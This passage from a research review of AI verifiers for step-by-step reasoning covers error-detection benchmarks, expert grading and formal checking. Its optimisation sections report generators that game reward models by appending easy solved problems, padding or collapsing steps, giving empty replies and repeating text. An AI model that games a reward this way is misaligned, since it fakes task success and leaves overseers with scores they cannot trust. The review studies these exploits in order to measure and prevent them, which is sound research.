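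The main measure combines two F1 scores, one for recognising good steps and one for bad steps. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. The best models tested were o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, which both scored 68.8. The seven-billion-parameter verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels scored 65.5. These models are now old, but the differences between types of fault are still informative.

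| Planted fault | People | Zhang and colleagues' verifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.5 | 71.1 |
| A statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| A step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 57.6 | 62.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 55.1 | 62.4 |
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 49.0 | 57.0 |

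The lowest scores partly reflect how the benchmark defines an error. A redundant step can be valid, so a verifier of step validity should accept it, but the benchmark would count this as an error. The scores for missing conditions are more worrying, because a missing condition can make an inference invalid while every sentence in the solution remains true and well written, as with the unstated premise behind line 6 of the eagle proof.

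Some verifiers accepted almost everything. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B approved 95% of the correct steps but caught only 13% of the bad ones, while GPT-4o approved 83% and caught 58%. Skywork's 7B verifier had the opposite problem, approving 30% of the correct steps and catching 80% of the bad ones. It scored 36.2 in this analysis but 65.1 in the main results. A different acceptance threshold could explain the difference, in which case these percentages depend on the threshold as well as the verifier's ability.

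Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. GPT-4o might introduce a mistake in a style that gives it away, or leave later steps that no longer fit the altered one. ProcessBench, which contains human-labelled natural errors, provides a rough check. On it, Zhang and colleagues' final verifier beat one trained on PRM800K, which beat one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Verifiers with the same three kinds of training ranked in the same order on PRMBench, scoring 65.5, 52.0 and 47.0. The underlying models weren't all the same, but the agreement suggests that planted errors can distinguish strong verifiers from weak ones. It doesn't show that a verifier will miss the same share of natural errors as of planted ones.

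### Errors confirmed by a solver

When GPT-4o inserts an error into an argument written in ordinary language, someone has to judge whether the altered step is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided this by using propositional logic, which combines simple statements using words such as "and", "or" and "not". They generated 300 proofs with automatic theorem provers and corrupted 53 of them, for example by negating the conclusion of a step. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements true, to confirm that each corrupted step didn't follow from its premises.

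They also made harmless changes to many steps, by adding an irrelevant premise or writing out a formula in full instead of referring to it by name. Neither change can make a valid step invalid, so a model had to ignore both while detecting the harmful changes. If it rejected a proof, it also had to identify the faulty step.

The table gives results for five models. The first column follows approximately from the paper's overall figures.

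| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Corrupted proofs rejected | Corrupted proofs rejected for the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 91% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 60% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 94% | 2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the valid proofs, so its high rejection rate on corrupted proofs is little evidence that it can detect errors. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.2 rejected 91% of the corrupted proofs, but in more than a quarter of all the corrupted proofs it did so without finding the real error (last column). With only 53 corrupted proofs, most figures in the last two columns have a margin of error of about 10 points.

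These results support the reply that stronger models resist perturbations, but only for proofs of moderate length. About 95% of the proofs had 150 steps or fewer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested four models on 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines with many nested assumptions, after planting a single error in nine of them. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 69% of these proofs correctly, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. Accepting every proof would have scored 82%. High accuracy on the shorter proofs didn't carry over to the long ones, though models released since then may do better.

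Another of their tests helps to answer the objection that planted errors are unusually easy to detect. It used 300 shorter proofs, most of them written by language models and containing the models' own mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 97% of these proofs correctly, compared with 98% on the test with solver-confirmed errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94% compared with 95%, and GPT-5.2 scored 95% compared with 88%. The comparison is rough because the proofs in the two tests differed in notation and length, but it gives no sign that these models can detect only artificial errors.

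Surrounding text can also affect whether a model notices an error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took incorrect proofs by nine strong models and selected one invalid step from each. They showed each step on its own to the model that wrote it and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Every model rejected all of its own invalid steps (58 to 161 per model) and gave a counterexample. For instance, GPT-5.2 had deduced A15 from "A16 or A15" in the middle of a proof, but recognized the mistake when it saw the step alone.

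Models were also inconsistent when checking whole proofs. GPT-5 rejected one proof because a step removed a double negation without using the required rule, but it accepted another proof that took the same shortcut. The shortcut is logically sound, so a test of step validity alone would not have revealed this inconsistency in enforcing the proof system's rules.

The results for isolated steps favour verifiers that check one step at a time, as NLProofS does. But the experiment included only invalid steps, so it doesn't show how often the models would reject valid ones. Isolating a step is also much easier in logical notation, where each step lists its premises. In ordinary language, someone first has to work out which premises the step depends on, and some may be unstated.

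## Optimisation studies: what happens when search or training pursues the score

A verifier's accuracy on a test set measures how well it judges the text a generator ordinarily writes, but search and training change that text. Suppose one solution in 10,000 is an evasive reply that the verifier wrongly scores at 0.99. A test set of 1,000 solutions will probably contain no such reply, but a large enough search will probably find one and choose it. In training, each high reward for such a reply also makes the generator more likely to write it again.

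*Verifier exploitation* occurs when search or training raises the verifier's score without making the reasoning more valid. It can happen even if the generator wasn't designed to deceive. If the generator occasionally produces a flawed text that scores highly, search can select that text and training can make similar texts more likely.

### Early findings

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write many solutions to each grade-school problem and a verifier trained on answer-key labels choose one. With six-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding bad solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and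 suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. Such cues can work well on ordinary solutions but leave many ways for a bad one to score highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely, though for general instructions instead of reasoning. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" models on the labels. They then optimised responses for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

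The gold score first rose and then fell, both when the proxy chose the best of *n* responses and when it supplied the reward in training. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best of *n*: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula based on results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

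By that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Selection reaches that second point only with a very large *n*, because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. If the score peaked at 100 responses, the whole gain would not disappear until about five million. Training can move much further from the original generator, because each update starts where the last one ended.

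The fall in gold score suggests that some kinds of bad response systematically earn very high proxy scores. Random noise can't easily explain it. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, the proxy score would overstate the improvement (the winner's curse), but responses with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out a gap in these results.

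The 2026 paper notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no explicit formula for its effect. It also cites later work that found the same rise and fall when using training methods that have no separate reward model.

### What a KL penalty on the generator can do

A common safeguard is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original state. (LEAP's penalty applied to the verifier instead.) Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original generator, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result may depend on the training settings.

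The reason an early stop can help is clearer from the generator that best balances score and penalty. For a penalty of strength τ, as Juneja, Nathani and Wang show in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), that generator's probabilities satisfy

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / τ)

Suppose that the evasive reply, originally one solution in 10,000, scores 1.0 and everything else scores 0.3. The reply then makes up 0.3% of the new generator's output at τ = 0.2, 10% at τ = 0.1 and 99% at τ = 0.05. The output goes from mostly normal to useless over a narrow range of settings. The safe setting depends on how rare the reply is and how highly it scores, and developers usually don't know either in advance.

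### Guided search with larger budgets

Yu and colleagues, whose guided search beat plain sampling with one complete solution but lost with 32, also broke their results down by difficulty. The table shows guided search's solve rate minus plain sampling's, in percentage points, on MATH, a set of competition problems. One verifier predicted whether a partial solution would succeed, and the other learned from Math-Shepherd's step labels.

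| Problems | Success verifier, 1 solution | Success verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search therefore lost the most on hard problems, where it should be most useful. But a problem counted as solved if any of the 32 solutions had the right answer, which favours plain sampling because its solutions are more varied. The same reversal might not occur when a user has to submit one answer.

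Choosing paths partly at random reduced the damage. Each path's chance of selection was proportional to exp(score / *T*), where *T* is a constant. When *T* was 10, a path that scored 1 had only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 0, so the choice was almost random. Even so, this method was between 1.6 and 11.2 percentage points more likely to keep at least one promising path than the verifier's strict ranking was. This may be because the highest-scoring paths resemble each other, so a single misjudgement can eliminate every good alternative.

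Fadeeva and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, using 100 problems from each of three datasets. More computation could make results worse when the search aggressively maximised noisy scores, while sampling-based methods were more stable. Aggressive search remained competitive on MATH, probably because the verifier's training data resembled those problems.

### "Reward Under Attack"

Training puts more pressure on a verifier than search does. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first measured how editing solutions changed the scores two verifiers gave them, then trained a generator on verifier scores. They used GPT-4o to edit examples from ProcessBench. The verifiers were the 7B model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels and Skywork's 7B model. The table shows the average change in score.

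| Edit | Zhang and colleagues' verifier | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

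The first four edits preserve the reasoning and, as they should, barely changed either verifier's scores. The large drops after changes to the numbers also show the direction of the effect, which Xu and colleagues hadn't measured. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a solution's score is its lowest step score in the first column and its last step score in the second.

The paper gives conflicting results for unrelated questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with most score changes around −0.8, while the other verifier largely misses them. But the summary table shows a larger average drop for the other verifier. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its changes could have been −0.8 or lower. The text and table therefore can't both be right, and it remains unclear which verifier is worse at detecting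 a mismatched question.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that deliberate attacks could greatly raise the scores that the smallest Skywork verifier gave to flawed solutions, but had little success against the two larger verifiers.

The training experiment used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and problems from the 2024 AIME. When a small Skywork verifier supplied the reward, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. This verifier's score is meant to estimate the chance of success, so by the end it was far too high.

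To test how much of the reward came from wording, the researchers had the trained generator's solutions to the 2025 AIME rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork verifier's scores by only 0.02, which suggests that the generator had learned to use phrases that the verifier scored particularly highly. The other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

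With Zhang and colleagues' verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a verifier that checks only step validity should accept it. The failure comes mostly from using validity alone as the reward, because a generator can avoid invalid steps by never attempting the problem.

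These results are weaker evidence about verifiers in general than they first appear, because the generator could barely solve the problems to begin with. An accuracy of 3–4% is about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. If nearly all of a generator's attempts are wrong, the verifier has almost no correct ones to reward, so most of what training reinforces will be wrong whatever scores the verifier gives. A control run rewarded by the answer key would have shown whether this generator could learn from these problems at all.

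The training runs also covered only two verifiers. Changing the numbers in a question lowered the scores of Zhang and colleagues' verifier by 0.85, although the solution was just as fluent. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, which is too strong for this verifier.

### Which scoring rule invites which exploit

Verifiers can provide useful rewards when the generator is stronger. Rahman and colleagues used their verifiers, trained on majority-vote labels, to train a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They tried four ways of turning the verifier's output into a reward, and each had its own weakness.

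| Scoring rule | What the generator learned to do |
|---|---|
| Reward the verifier's final verdict | Add an unrelated problem with a correct solution |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split easy operations into many steps |
| Reward only correct steps in accepted solutions, and penalise only incorrect steps in rejected ones | Write ever more steps |
| Combine the verdict with step rewards divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

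The first exploit worked because the verifier read everything the generator wrote. After failing at a hard problem, the generator would add an easy one, such as a matrix multiplication, and solve it correctly. The verifier judged the easy problem and accepted the response. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps for the verifiers that judged each solution step, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A format check that required exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this exploit.

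Under the second rule, adding easy steps raises the reward by lowering the share of bad steps. A solution with 2 bad steps out of 19 gets 0.36 for its steps, and one with 2 out of 39 gets 0.38. The difference is small, but the training method rescales rewards within each group of solutions. If all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, which ones training favours depends only on their share of correct steps. In one example, the generator's solution to a problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, with single lines of arithmetic spread over several steps.

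The third rule fails because the verifier finds few of the errors in very long solutions. In a rejected solution, the rule penalises only the steps that the verifier marks as incorrect, so a long bad solution can receive almost no penalty.

The fourth rule has the opposite effect. Each step in a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1, while the only step in a correct one-step solution earns 1. Training compares every step with the average across all solutions, so the single step gets far more credit. Writing the solution as one step also removes the separate steps that the verifier was supposed to check.

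With the format check, rewarding the verdict of the verifier that explained each step raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from about 30% to 41%, compared with 38% for rewards from the answer key. Random rewards produced no improvement, so further training alone doesn't explain the gain. Rewarding agreement among the generator's own answers worked at first, but accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps, when the generator learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

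The verifier that gave only step verdicts reached just 34%, even though it had scored slightly higher on ProcessBench. So a verifier's accuracy on fixed solutions can be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that process reward models often help with selection and search but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning.

### Crediting the worst step

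Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced one common exploit to the way training assigns credit. The standard method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, finds the step with the lowest reward, gives that reward to it and every earlier step, and gives later steps zero. Here are both calculations for an invented solution:

| Step | Verifier's reward | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
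|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes an algebra error | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4. Simplifies the result | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

The sum makes restating and planning more likely even though the solution fails. In the experiments, a generator trained this way learned to discuss the problem without solving it. Training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

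With the minimum, the same generator reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with answer-key rewards. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of answer-key training in about 30% as many training steps. The verifier was trained on PRM800K's human labels, and this run used no answer key.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to add easy steps, but each additional step can then lower the score but never raise it. In every run that relied only on the verifier, the generator eventually learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. In the run that reached 49.3, this began around training step 270. The reported score comes from the best saved version, so it doesn't reflect the collapse. Cheng and colleagues blame the verifier's design, because it scores each step with no information about whether anything will follow. Tiwari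 and colleagues' second run also scored solutions by their lowest step, and its generator failed in much the same way.

The KL penalty did little to prevent these failures. Cheng et al. and Rahman et al. both set its strength to 0.001, which is far too weak, according to the formula for the optimal balance of score and penalty, to stop a rare exploit from becoming common once training has found it.

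### Adding answer checks

Checking replies against an answer key can catch the empty ones. Cheng and colleagues added answer checks for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used only the verifier's reward for the rest. Training was then stable, and the average benchmark score rose from 49.3 to 53.3.

Nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0 with the answer checks and 45.4 without them. The combination also did best with two other generators, by 2 to 3 points, so it probably helps a little, but its clearer benefit is preventing collapse.

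Answer checks can be exploited too. When the researchers doubled the weight of the verifier's rewards, training collapsed at step 365, even with answer checks. Some long, repetitive solutions had begun to end in correct answers, so they passed the answer check, and the verifier didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Within five updates, the generator was repeating itself constantly. Withholding the reward when a program detected repetition didn't help much, because the generator found forms of repetition that the program missed.

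An answer check also does nothing about bad arguments with right answers, and for proofs there may be no final answer to check.

### Training the verifier against a generator

Another approach is to find the verifier's weaknesses during its own training. Juneja and colleagues train two eight-billion-parameter models against each other. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to write an incorrect version that looks right. The verifier then judges the result. A separate program, the *correctness oracle*, determines the true label, and the two models receive these rewards:

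| New step, according to the oracle | Verifier's judgement | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

As the verifier improves, the generator has to write subtler errors. In one problem, the faces of a die change after a roll, depending on the result. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chances in the two cases correctly, as 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4. The first case happens only a third of the time, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

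LEAP retrained its verifier on false proofs only once, but here the errors keep changing as the verifier learns. Half of the steps the verifier trains on are correct, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. Without the older errors, the verifier could lose the ability to detect a mistake once the generator stopped making it.

A KL penalty also discourages both models from moving away from their initial versions, and a bonus rewards varied output. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a test on three benchmarks. Juneja and colleagues report no such test for the KL penalty, so its contribution is unknown. They prove that under certain conditions the game approaches an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing alone. But an equilibrium doesn't guarantee an accurate verifier, because the generator may be unable to produce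 some kinds of error.

In tests, the verifier guided four language models through five mathematics benchmarks, with up to five candidates for each step. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest existing verifier, and 5.3 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems unlike the training data.

The individual scores in the paper give a smaller average gain of 2.3 points. The gain is 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench, so the paper may have named the wrong benchmark. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the new verifier scored 0.9 points lower. These results still fit the claim that adversarial training mainly helps with unfamiliar problems, but the benefit is modest.

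### The oracle as the new weak point

The whole method depends on the oracle's labels. The oracle compares the new step with the original from the worked solution. It first checks that the two are similar in length and wording but not identical. It then compares their formulas and numbers, and looks for illegal algebra, inconsistent units and theorems used without their preconditions. The rule as printed labels a step incorrect only if it fails all of these later checks. An ordinary arithmetic slip wouldn't fail them all, so the actual program presumably follows a different rule.

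An oracle that labels steps by comparing them with a reference can mislabel valid reasoning. Suppose an orchard has 12 rows of 8 trees, and the original step calculates 12 × 8 = 96. A new step might calculate that half the orchard has 12 × 4 = 48 trees. This is true and could lead to the same answer, but its formula and result differ from the reference. If the oracle labels the step incorrect, the generator earns a reward when the verifier accepts it, and the verifier learns to reject a valid step. The generator could then succeed by writing valid steps that the oracle mislabels instead of finding real errors that the verifier misses.

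The oracle can also make the opposite mistake, because the printed rule doesn't label a step incorrect if its formula is equivalent to the reference. A step that reaches the right formula by applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold would escape that label, and the generator would be penalised for writing it. This may explain the finished verifier's most notable weakness. The verifier accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate one by one, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function isn't always concave. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator was too small to produce such errors, but a larger generator wouldn't help if the oracle mislabelled them.

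The finished verifier also worked as a reward. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 86.8% on MATH500 when trained with it, compared with 83.0% when trained with the strongest existing verifier and 80.0% with answer-key rewards alone. But the reward included an answer check, which could have prevented some exploits. It also summed the verifier's scores across all steps, a method that encouraged empty discussion in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A stricter test of robustness would be to train a new generator on the finished verifier's scores alone and have experts check whether its arguments stayed valid as the scores rose.

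## Comparison studies: verifiers against expert graders and formal proof checkers

To find out whether a verifier's scores track valid reasoning, researchers need another way to tell which arguments are valid. They have mainly either asked experts to grade the arguments or used a program to translate them into a formal language and a proof checker to test the translations. However, experts disagree with each other, and a translation may change the meaning of the original text.

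### What the experts graded

ProcessBench, the source of many of the scores in earlier sections, excludes 30% of the solutions that people annotated for it because the annotators agreed too little, according to *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The remaining solutions are presumably the clearer cases, so verifiers would probably score lower on the full set.

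*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 whole proofs that language models wrote, including proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the graders judged 43% of the proofs correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched the graders' 85.4% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 90.4%.

The model is probably further behind people than this five-point gap suggests. If the baseline is the rate at which two graders agree, and graders make mistakes independently, then each grader is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.905. Even a perfect verifier would match such labels only 95% of the time, so one that matches 85.4% of them is wrong about 11% of the time, roughly twice as often as a grader.

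Human labels also make good training data. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on *The Open Proof Corpus* matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and came close to GPT-5, the best model tested. The 2026 ProofVerifier model, which is the same size but was trained mostly on labels from language models, scored 75.7% on the same corpus, up from 70.8% before training. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested it on ProofBench, a human-annotated set designed for finer-grained grading, where its score rose from 59.3% to 67.5%. ProofVerifier's training therefore improved its grading of new proofs, but training on human verdicts from the same source as the test seems to work much better.

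*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the four tests. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematical experts, most of them with advanced graduate training, labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, with the official solutions for reference. Three rounds of review followed, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

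A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first error, and 75.7 when it judged every step and the first one it rejected counted as its answer.

These models are now old. The best recent figure on similar material is from 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% on human-graded olympiad proofs, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs. That test used different proofs and asked for a single verdict on each, so it doesn't show how much better current models are at finding the faulty step.

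### Missed errors and false alarms

Pandit and colleagues report two averages of each verifier's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. If *m* is the ordinary mean and *h* the harmonic mean, the two accuracies are

m ± √(m(m − h))

For the weaker verifiers, the lower value is the accuracy on incorrect steps. The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Verifier | False alarms (correct steps rejected) | Missed errors (incorrect steps accepted) |
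|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 90% |

Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-5 had the best average error rates, about 6% on one kind of step and 21% on the other, but the averages alone don't show which rate belongs to which kind.

The labelling rule explains some of the missed errors. Annotators marked a step as incorrect if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if it followed from the previous steps. A verifier that checks step validity should accept such a step, but the benchmark counts this as a missed error. The rule can't explain the low scores for finding the first error, since no mistake comes before that step.

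The errors that verifiers miss are often gaps in the argument. Pandit and colleagues found that one verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, repeatedly accepted insufficiently supported claims in solutions to several olympiad problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. These examples come from a single verifier, but they are consistent with the PRMBench results, where missing conditions were harder to detect than false statements.

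Letting a verifier reason for longer helped more than asking it repeatedly. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-20B's harmonic mean from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments made little difference. A majority vote can't catch an error that most of the judgments miss. DeepSeekMath-V2's rule for combining checks avoids this weakness.

Verifiers may also be too lenient with their own work. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that models in the Open Proof Corpus study were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise missed more errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

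Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one, because models were right more often when judging steps than when writing them. That comparison favours checking, because if 60% of a model's steps are correct, a verifier that accepts every step is also right 60% of the time. Even a slight ability to detect errors can then make the checking score higher.

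### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) studies judgments of whether several premises together entail a conclusion. In earlier work, including the collection of Entailer's training data, annotators were asked little more than whether the reasoning goes wrong, so some required strict deduction while others accepted common sense.

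In one of their examples, the premises are that Ordos City is predominantly rural and that predominantly rural areas in China are often in the west. The conclusion is that Ordos is in western China. A lenient annotator might accept this as a reasonable guess, but a strict one would reject it because "often" allows exceptions.

Weir and colleagues replaced the single question with ratings from 1 to 5. Annotators first rate each premise for relevance, redundancy and, for the science questions, factual accuracy. They then rate whether the premises together are sufficient, following more than 30 rules that link this rating to the others. For example, if any premise is rated 3 or lower, the sufficiency rating can be at most 4. A sufficiency rating of 4 or 5 counts as entailment, so the Ordos argument, which gets a 2, does not.

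Four of the researchers rated about 1,000 arguments, and each argument received two ratings. The table compares the consistency of these ratings with that of two earlier datasets. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance, so it is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol | 79% | 0.53 |
| Entailer's data | 70% | 0.34 |
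| Arguments written by GPT-3 | 61% | 0.31 |

The new protocol probably explains only part of the higher agreement, because the annotators wrote the rules together and practised on shared examples before working separately, and the earlier datasets had different annotators and arguments. An alpha of 0.53 is still far from perfect. When the annotators discussed their disagreements, they attributed most of them to oversights, such as missing a flaw in the reasoning.

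The protocol also changed what the labels mean. For science questions, a false premise lowers the sufficiency rating, even though an inference from a false premise can be valid. None of the arguments for wrong science answers passed. On a second set of questions, taken from Wikipedia, the annotators didn't rate factual accuracy, and some arguments for wrong answers passed. A verifier trained on the science labels therefore learns to judge validity and truth together, whereas Tafjord and colleagues had deliberately separated them for Entailer.

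Only 27% of the arguments passed, and all of them were written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Almost half contained an irrelevant premise.

Weir and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply the protocol to 24,000 arguments of each kind, and trained a small RoBERTa classifier on GPT-4's ratings. Of the science arguments that the classifier accepted, 68% were good, compared with 55% of those that GPT-4 accepted. But the classifier accepted only 57% of the good arguments, while GPT-4 accepted 90%.

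A system that searches for proofs answered 79.2% of EntailmentBank questions correctly when it used verifiers trained this way, up from 72.8%. Its score for proof quality rose from 71.6 to 75.2, but GPT-4 assigned those scores with the same protocol it had used to label the training data. Human ratings would be better evidence that the proofs improved.

### Checking a translation by machine

In formal checking, a language model usually translates the argument into logic or a proof language, a program checks the translation, and the system reports the result in ordinary language.

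In the second stage, a solver searches for a counterexample or a proof. Take the step from "Greta is a heron" and "Every heron is a bird" to "Greta is a bird." The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, "Greta is not a bird", to the premises and looks for a case where all three statements are true. No such case exists, so the step is valid. For the step from "Greta has feathers" to "Greta can fly", the solver finds a case where Greta has feathers and can't fly, so the step is invalid. Once the translation is fixed, the wording of the original argument has no effect on this search.

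The verdict can still depend on the translation. A solver accepts the last step of the eagle proof only if the translation treats "Carnivores only eat animals" as a definition, and the solver cannot check whether the author meant it as one.

A translation that loses information the argument needs can make the checker reject a valid step, and one that silently corrects a mistake can make it accept an invalid step.

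Translating everyday text into formal logic very often loses information. Lee, Liu and colleagues' prover recovered at most 7.4% of EntailmentBank's inferences from a single attempt at translation. They describe two causes of the loss. One is *arbitrariness*, which means that the same sentence has many reasonable translations that don't fit together. The other is *brittleness*, the loss of synonyms and common knowledge that readers use without noticing.

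Inconsistent translation seems to be a large part of the problem, because the prover did almost as well with one well-chosen translation per sentence (31.1%) as when it could use any of 16 candidates. Choosing those translations relied on knowing that the inferences were good. A verifier that tried many translations until one produced a proof would also have more chances to prove a bad argument.

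*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar risk for computer programs. A model can write a formal specification so weak that the proof is easy, even though the specification doesn't capture what the program is supposed to do.

### LeanSide

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors in a university linear algebra course. Their system splits a student's proof into small claims. A language model writes each claim as a statement in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and a second stage tries to prove each statement. Finally, a model turns Lean's output back into ordinary language, so students can compare how the system interpreted each step with what they meant.

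In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 fully correct, 24 correct but incomplete, and 57 wrong in at least one step. The system seldom accepted the incorrect or incomplete proofs. Of the 56 correct proofs, it accepted 41 (73%), reported an error in 11, and called 4 incomplete.

The table shows the results for individual steps. The second row leaves out steps with unfaithful translations.

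| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Translation unfaithful | 18 of 1,038 (2%) | 22 of 117 (19%) |
| Translation faithful but verdict wrong | 40 of 1,020 (4%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |

When the translation was faithful, the system almost never accepted an incorrect step. It did so only when it misclassified the step as a repetition of a known fact, because it doesn't check repetitions.

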